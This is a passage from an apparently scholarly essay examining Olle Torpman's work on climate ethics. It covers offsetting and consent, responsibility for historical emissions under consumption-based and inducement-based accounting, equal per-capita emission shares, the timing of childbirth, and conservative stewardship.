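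Implicit consent offers a solution. Torpman accepts that one person who offsets to zero obliges others to do so if they can, which suggests that people consent, through their own conduct, to a level of net emissions. If so, anyone who emits something has consented to others' having net emissions of zero, and Karin does nothing wrong provided she offsets everything. This is an inference, though it is probably the best way to reconcile what he says about offsetting. It requires describing her conduct rather abstractly, in terms of net emissions, because a subsistence farmer has never done anything much like flying to Florida and paying a company to offset the flight.

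Torpman's way of counting emissions also weakens his objection to the delay. He allows that one might count them over a lifetime, so a person could make up for excess emissions in earlier years by emitting less later. If Karin can make up for this year's flight by not flying in her sixties, it is hard to see why trees that take twenty years to absorb the carbon are too slow.

Even if offsetting can work, Karin would need to do more than offset her flight when she buys the ticket. Torpman requires people to offset all their luxury emissions, and he notes that those who offset a flight or a hamburger often leave out the rest. The offsetting project must also respect people's rights, so Karin could not use a plantation that drives villagers off their land.

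### Whether future victims can consent or be paid

Someone born in 2100 can't agree to anything now, and on Torpman's premises nobody else can agree for them, because others cannot give away a person's rights. The future person could consent later, in words or by emitting as much themselves, but then whether Karin acted permissibly would depend on how people live after she is dead. Torpman does not discuss this possibility.

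Karin might try to compensate future people by leaving them money. On Nordhaus's figures she would have to invest $14.80, which at 5.5% would grow to about $3,100 in a century. Divided among ten billion people, that is less than a millionth of a dollar each. Broome considers "surrogate compensation", an international scheme that would pay large populations instead of individuals. Libertarians should doubt even this, because paying a country is not the same as paying the person whose boundary one has crossed.

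The closest thing to a fund in Torpman's work is his recommendation that people take out insurance when they engage in risky activities that cross nobody's boundary unless something goes wrong. The insurance would let them pay compensation if they do cross one. He does not extend the idea to emissions. Even if he did, insurance would only help people put right a wrong they had already done.

Payment also presupposes that the victims would have existed without the flight. Broome suggests that one person's emissions alter few identities, which would support this assumption, but his suggestion is hard to reconcile with his later view of the weather. If Karin's flight changes when and where storms occur, it will also change when people conceive, and after enough generations nearly everyone will owe their existence partly to her flight. On Torpman's account of consent, those who are glad to be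 alive would then have no complaint about the flight, whether or not she had offset its emissions.

Prevention looks more promising than consent or payment, at least for people born after the trees have absorbed as much carbon as was emitted. The delay that troubles Torpman hardly affects them, since almost all of the extra warmth will have gone. Trees that grow too late to help the man in the heatwave would still be in time for most of the people whom the carbon might otherwise have affected over thousands of years, provided somebody keeps replanting the forest. But this works only if the warming is what crosses people's boundaries. Torpman also counts contact with the emitted molecules as a crossing, and trees can't selectively remove the molecules Karin emitted.

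## Who answers for past emissions, and what later generations are owed

About half of the greenhouse gas emitted by people since 1750 went into the air before 1990. Many of those who emitted it are dead, so they cannot repair the damage or pay for it. In *Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting and Historical Emissions*, Torpman (2022) asks who among the living has remedial responsibility for these emissions. Remedial responsibility is the duty to put a bad situation right, whether or not one is to blame for it.

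Torpman defines historical emissions as those of people now dead, and dates them from 1750 to 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report and emitters could no longer claim ignorance. These criteria don't quite match, because many people who emitted before 1990 are still alive, but the hard cases are the older emissions.

Torpman thinks a good answer to who is responsible for past emissions must explain why those people are responsible, and they must be able to do something about the problem. Governments mostly use production-based accounting, which attributes emissions to those who produce goods and services. For old emissions, those producers are dead and can do nothing. Consumption-based accounting attributes emissions to those who consume the goods and services. Living people use houses, railways and hospitals that earlier generations built, so under this method they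 are responsible for part of the emissions from construction.

### A bridge from 1950

Suppose a county emitted 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide building a bridge in 1950. The bridge will last 100 years, and 10,000 people use it equally each year. Torpman works through a similar case, an apartment house from 1850, by spreading the emissions over the building's life and dividing each year's share among the residents. For the bridge, this gives 50 tonnes a year, or 5 kilograms per user. If Karin has used it for twenty years, she is responsible for 100 kilograms, about a twentieth of the emissions from her flight to Florida. She could meet this duty by paying to limit climate change, to help people adapt to it, or to compensate those it harms.

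The people who used the bridge in its first 75 years are responsible for 3,750 tonnes. If people now dead made half of those crossings, they are responsible for 1,875 of those tonnes. Drivers who burned petrol on the bridge in 1950 are also responsible for the resulting emissions, because they used up the petrol. Torpman accepts this, and claims only that his method assigns more historical emissions to living people than production-based accounting does.

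The method works only if consuming something means using it. If it meant buying, the county would have consumed the whole bridge in 1950, and Karin would inherit nothing. Torpman defends defining consumption more broadly, as use, by pointing out that the first owner of a second-hand phone clearly hasn't used it up. The calculation also depends on guessing how long the bridge will last. If the county demolishes it after 80 years, each year's share should have been 62.5 tonnes, and everyone who crossed it was assigned too small a share of the emissions. Torpman is probably right that rough estimates are good enough.

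### Whether using the bridge is enough

The usual reason for holding consumers responsible for emissions is that producers would not emit if nobody wanted their goods. This reasoning makes sense for a new phone, but not for concrete poured in 1950, because Karin was born in 1985 and could not have led anyone to pour it.

Torpman expects a related worry, that Karin could neither foresee nor avoid those emissions. He replies that she only needs to be able to foresee and avoid her own use of the bridge, and she can. But if she stays off it, the emissions are no lower, and the other 9,999 users become responsible for her 5 kilograms. Avoidability normally matters because someone who could have avoided an act could have prevented the harm, whereas Karin could have avoided only responsibility for her share of the emissions.

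Her connection to the old emissions seems to be that she benefits from them. Some philosophers think this is enough. In *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, Duus-Otterström (2024) argues that present people may have special duties because they benefit from past emissions, against Axel Gosseries's claim that emissions before 1990 are morally unimportant for present climate duties. Torpman, however, rejects both the beneficiary-pays principle and the principle that those most able to pay should do so, saying that neither can easily explain why these people are the right ones to pay. Without Karin's demand, his own answer has much the same difficulty.

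Laura García-Portela's commentary on the article is subtitled "Some Skeptical Remarks", and Torpman (2022) replied to it in the same issue. He restates his claim fairly modestly, saying that changing the accounting method would *contribute* to solving the problem, to the extent that living people consume goods in which old emissions are embedded.

García-Portela returned to the subject with Eike Düvel in *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* (2026). They hold that emissions should be assigned to those who are morally responsible for them. People are responsible only if they helped cause the emissions, could have known the consequences and could have avoided emitting. Düvel and García-Portela compare the choice to friends splitting a restaurant bill. The friends need an account of who ordered what only if each should pay for their own order, not if the richest friend pays or the one who enjoyed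 the meal most.

Düvel and García-Portela still favour consumption-based accounting for recent emissions, with reservations. It attributes more emissions to rich countries, whose people tend to know more about climate change and can more easily cut back. China's emissions, for example, fall from 8 tonnes per person to 7.2 if one counts consumption instead of production. But they argue that nobody is morally responsible for emissions in the 1950s, so their approach attributes the bridge's 5,000 tonnes to no one. They take Torpman to think that a method is better if it attributes more emissions. They reply that victims can still get help, because once those responsible have paid their share, others can cover the rest according to their means.

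This is a good answer if the only question is who should pay for the damage. But Torpman also asks how to divide the emissions that the atmosphere can still absorb. If countries that have already used a lot should get less, somebody has to record how much each country used, including in 1950, because a country's ability to pay doesn't show that.

One could also attribute the bridge's emissions to the state on whose territory the county built it, since states outlive their citizens. Torpman objects that if groups could carry responsibility across generations, any accounting method would solve the problem, and living people would suffer for what others did. The objection has some force, but Karin, who did not build the bridge, might complain that his solution also makes her suffer for what others did.

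In his chapter of *Global Climate Justice* (Corvino and Andina 2023), Corvino gives up on making people pay for all past emissions. He proposes instead that whoever emits from now on should pay the full social cost, and that rich countries should pass part of the proceeds to poorer ones, which are more exposed to the damage. This avoids the puzzle about emitters who have died, but under this principle people who inherited wealth from cheap pollution keep it.

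### Passing the bill forward

Consumption-based accounting also applies to what people build now. If Sweden opens a tunnel next year and Maja drives through it in 2150, she takes on part of the emissions from building it. Torpman sees this as an advantage because it gives people a reason to make things that last. He considers the objection that they would have less reason to clean up their production, since later users would share responsibility for the emissions. He replies that people have reason both to make things last and to produce them cleanly, because cleaner production makes the climate safer and leaves more of the carbon budget for other things.

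Another objection is that a tonne emitted today does more damage than one emitted later, and a method that spreads responsibility over a century ignores this. Torpman answers that accounting determines whose emissions they are, while other principles must determine when and how to deal with them. That seems fair, but it doesn't address Maja's complaint. She had no say in how the builders made the cement, and if she needs the tunnel to get to work, she can hardly avoid using it. Torpman does accept that people with few options, such as a poor single mother who must drive her children to school, bear less responsibility, and the same might be true of Maja.

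### Inducement and outcome responsibility

A year later Torpman had concluded that none of the existing accounting methods would do. He argues this in *Inducement-Based Emissions Accounting*, a working paper in Campbell and Torpman (2023), *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*. He tests the methods on cases in which he thinks it is clear whose emissions they are:

- A company invents a device and pays a mining firm to extract the minerals for it. The emissions from the mining belong to the company, so it would be wrong to attribute them to whoever extracts the resources.
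- Consumers demand something that is not yet on the market, and a company starts making it. The emissions belong to the consumers, so production-based accounting is wrong.
- A company advertises a device that nobody had wanted, and people buy it. The emissions belong to the company, so consumption-based accounting is wrong.
- Ukraine defends itself against Russia's invasion with weapons that Poland made from Swedish iron ore. The emissions belong to Russia, which neither extracted, produced nor consumed anything, so even a method that divides them among all three roles is wrong.

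Torpman thinks the responsible parties all induced the emissions, meaning that they made them significantly more likely. Under inducement-based accounting, each agent is responsible for emissions in proportion to how much she induced them.

Russia's war in Ukraine is the most important case, because a mixed method might handle the others, but it is also the least convincing. People may want to charge Russia with the war's emissions because it started an unjust war. Torpman replies that Russia owes the duty to correct that wrong to Ukraine, and that this duty has nothing to do with emissions. But an aggressor is plausibly liable for all the damage its war does, including damage to third parties such as that caused by adding greenhouse gas to the air.

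The change of method makes a large difference for the bridge. Suppose that in 1949 a residents' petition raised the chance of construction from 10% to 40%, and the county council's vote then made it certain. The petition added 30 percentage points and the vote 60, so on a natural reading of the proposal the residents answer for about 1,670 tonnes and the council for 3,330. If nobody can reconstruct the probabilities, Torpman's rule of thumb is to divide the emissions evenly among those who induced them, which gives the residents and the council 2,500 tonnes each. Karin answers for none of it, because crossing a bridge in 2026 cannot make emissions in 1950 more likely. If her car wears down the surface, she helps induce new emissions from repairing it.

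Inducement-based accounting therefore assigns the old emissions to people who are now dead. Torpman doesn't draw this conclusion about the bridge or similar cases, though a footnote acknowledges that consumption-based accounting can capture some historical emissions. He comes closest when he imagines a world where people have stopped adding greenhouse gas to the air but still suffer from what is already there. Nobody in that world is inducing emissions, so he suggests dividing the costs by some other consideration, perhaps people's ability to pay or their benefits from emissions, both of which he had judged inadequate the year before.

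The two papers are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because he uses accounting for a different purpose in each. In the article it helps settle who should pay, while in the paper for Campbell and Torpman's volume he uses it only to determine whose emissions they are, and allows that a rich person with no net emissions may still have to help. The later view seems more plausible, but it means that something other than accounting has to solve the problem of historical emissions.

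Torpman's 2024 seminar paper concerns outcome responsibility, or what makes the results of an act count as a given agent's. According to the abstract on Stockholm University's page, he argues that this responsibility does not require foreseeability, that it comes in degrees, and that one should consider whether it can pass from one agent to another. On this view, the council can be outcome responsible for the warming its bridge caused, even though nobody on it had heard of global warming. If that responsibility could pass to later users along with the bridge, as a debt can pass with a house, Karin would have the link to 1950 that her crossings do not give her. This is an inference from the abstract, and it would need an explanation of why using a bridge is enough to take over the debt, when house buyers usually agree to it.

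### Equal shares of what is left

Emissions egalitarianism is the view that everyone should have an equal share of the emissions the atmosphere can still absorb. Torpman defends it in his chapter for Corvino and Andina as one step in a cap-and-trade scheme. In such a scheme, governments agree on a limit, divide it into permits, and then use them or sell them to each other. He prefers a version of the view that takes past emissions into account.

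Suppose two countries have equal populations. One has emitted 300 units, the other 100, and 200 units remain. If past emissions don't count, each country gets 100 of the remaining units. If they do count, each is entitled to half of all 600 units, so the country that has already used 300 gets nothing and the other gets 200. The result also depends on the accounting method. If 50 of the first country's units came from producing exports to the second, consumption-based accounting changes their past emissions to 250 and 150, so they get 50 and 150 of the remaining units.

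Torpman thinks the principle needs support from a more basic moral theory, and that several can supply it. If the atmosphere initially belongs to everyone, a libertarian can say that everyone has an equal right to use it. A utilitarian can say that equal shares would help governments agree and so increase welfare. He adds that a Kantian could consistently will that everyone emit an equal share, and that a virtuous person could plausibly recommend it. He describes fairness among individuals as the long-term goal, but doesn't offer it as a separate ground for the principle.

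The utilitarian ground holds only as long as equal shares remain the easiest thing to agree on. The Kantian ground is weak, since everyone could just as consistently will that people emit what they need. The libertarian ground is more promising but fits badly with Torpman's argument about boundary-crossing, since a permit from governments is not consent from the people affected.

Critics such as Simon Caney, Eric Posner and David Weisbach object that it makes little sense to divide emission permits without considering poverty, health, trade and development. A person without clean water may care much more about getting it than about getting a permit. Torpman replies that permits are not fully interchangeable with other goods, because nobody can live without emitting. He also argues that other principles can deal with poverty and health, and that governments will find it easier to agree on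 one issue at a time.

The argument from interchangeability supports a guaranteed minimum, but not equality above it. Leaving poverty to other principles is reasonable if somebody acts on them, but much less so if the division of permits is the only agreement poor countries are likely to get. Torpman partly allows for this by treating equal shares as a step towards a fairer world. He also thinks states should receive the permits in proportion to their populations, because distributing them to individuals worldwide would be impractical. That is sensible, but it makes citizens' shares depend on what their compatriots emitted long ago. He objected to this same dependence when others proposed attributing historical emissions to states.

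The chapter draws eight distinctions between versions of the principle, but none concerns whether people not yet born have a share. If the atmosphere belongs to everyone who will ever live, present people cannot divide the whole remaining budget among themselves. If it belongs only to the living, Maja has no claim to any of it. Torpman allows future permits to be divided unequally, but this does not settle the question, because those permits cover capacity that the atmosphere regains later.

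### When people have children

The number of people who need a share depends partly on when people have children. According to the PhilPeople abstract of *Reproductive Timing and Climate Change*, Torpman argues that this timing matters for the climate.

Suppose every couple has two children, everyone lives to 80, and each generation contains 100 people. If parents are 25 when their children are born, about 320 people are alive at any time. If they are 35, about 229 are alive, even though couples have the same number of children. Over 175 years, the first population produces seven new generations and the second produces five. If each person emits 5 tonnes a year, the first population emits about 1,600 tonnes a year and the second about 1,140.

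The difference takes decades to appear in full, but waiting to have a child has some effect sooner. At 5 tonnes a year, a child born in 2027 would emit 115 tonnes by 2050, and a child born in 2037 would emit 65. Both figures would be lower if emissions per person fell in the meantime, and once everyone lives without net emissions, the timing of births no longer matters for the climate.

Parents cannot have a reason to wait for the child's sake, because a child conceived ten years later would be a different person. If they have a duty to wait, they owe it to the other people who will share the climate. It is also unclear who is responsible for the child's emissions. Consumption-based accounting attributes most of them to the child, who does the consuming. Under inducement-based accounting, the parents might be responsible for some of them, since having a child makes those emissions much more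 likely. That would give parents a stronger reason to care about timing, but it could also make them responsible for their grandchildren's emissions, unless someone can say where a significant contribution ends. Torpman does not discuss parents in the working paper.

### What conservatives might preserve for successors

Torpman's work on conservatism leaves out future people, but stewardship could bring them in. In *Climate policies for conservatives*, an interview with the Institute for Futures Studies, he says that conservatism includes the idea of stewardship, and that people should preserve what is good, natural and has a long history. These reasons concern the past more than the future. Still, a steward normally looks after something for somebody, and if nature is worth preserving because it has lasted so long, it would be odd not to care what happens to it after one's own death.

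In the 2025 article, Torpman considers basing conservative ethics on a virtue of stewardship, which would lead to caution and care. He prefers a principle of preserving what is valuable, partly because it gives clearer guidance. Although he does not mention it, this principle, if extended into the future, also avoids the non-identity problem that weakens libertarian duties. A duty to preserve a forest or a stable social order does not depend on who will be alive to enjoy it.

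Conservatives value many things, and climate policy can bring those things into conflict. A mining town, for example, may have a hundred years of tradition. Torpman holds that people may not destroy one valuable thing to preserve another. This seems to rule out damaging the climate to keep the town going, but also closing the mine to protect the climate if the town's way of life would not survive. He says that large changes are permissible when they are needed to prevent more serious ones, which probably favours closing the mine. How strongly it does so depends on whether the changes Maja will live through count as much as those the miners face now.
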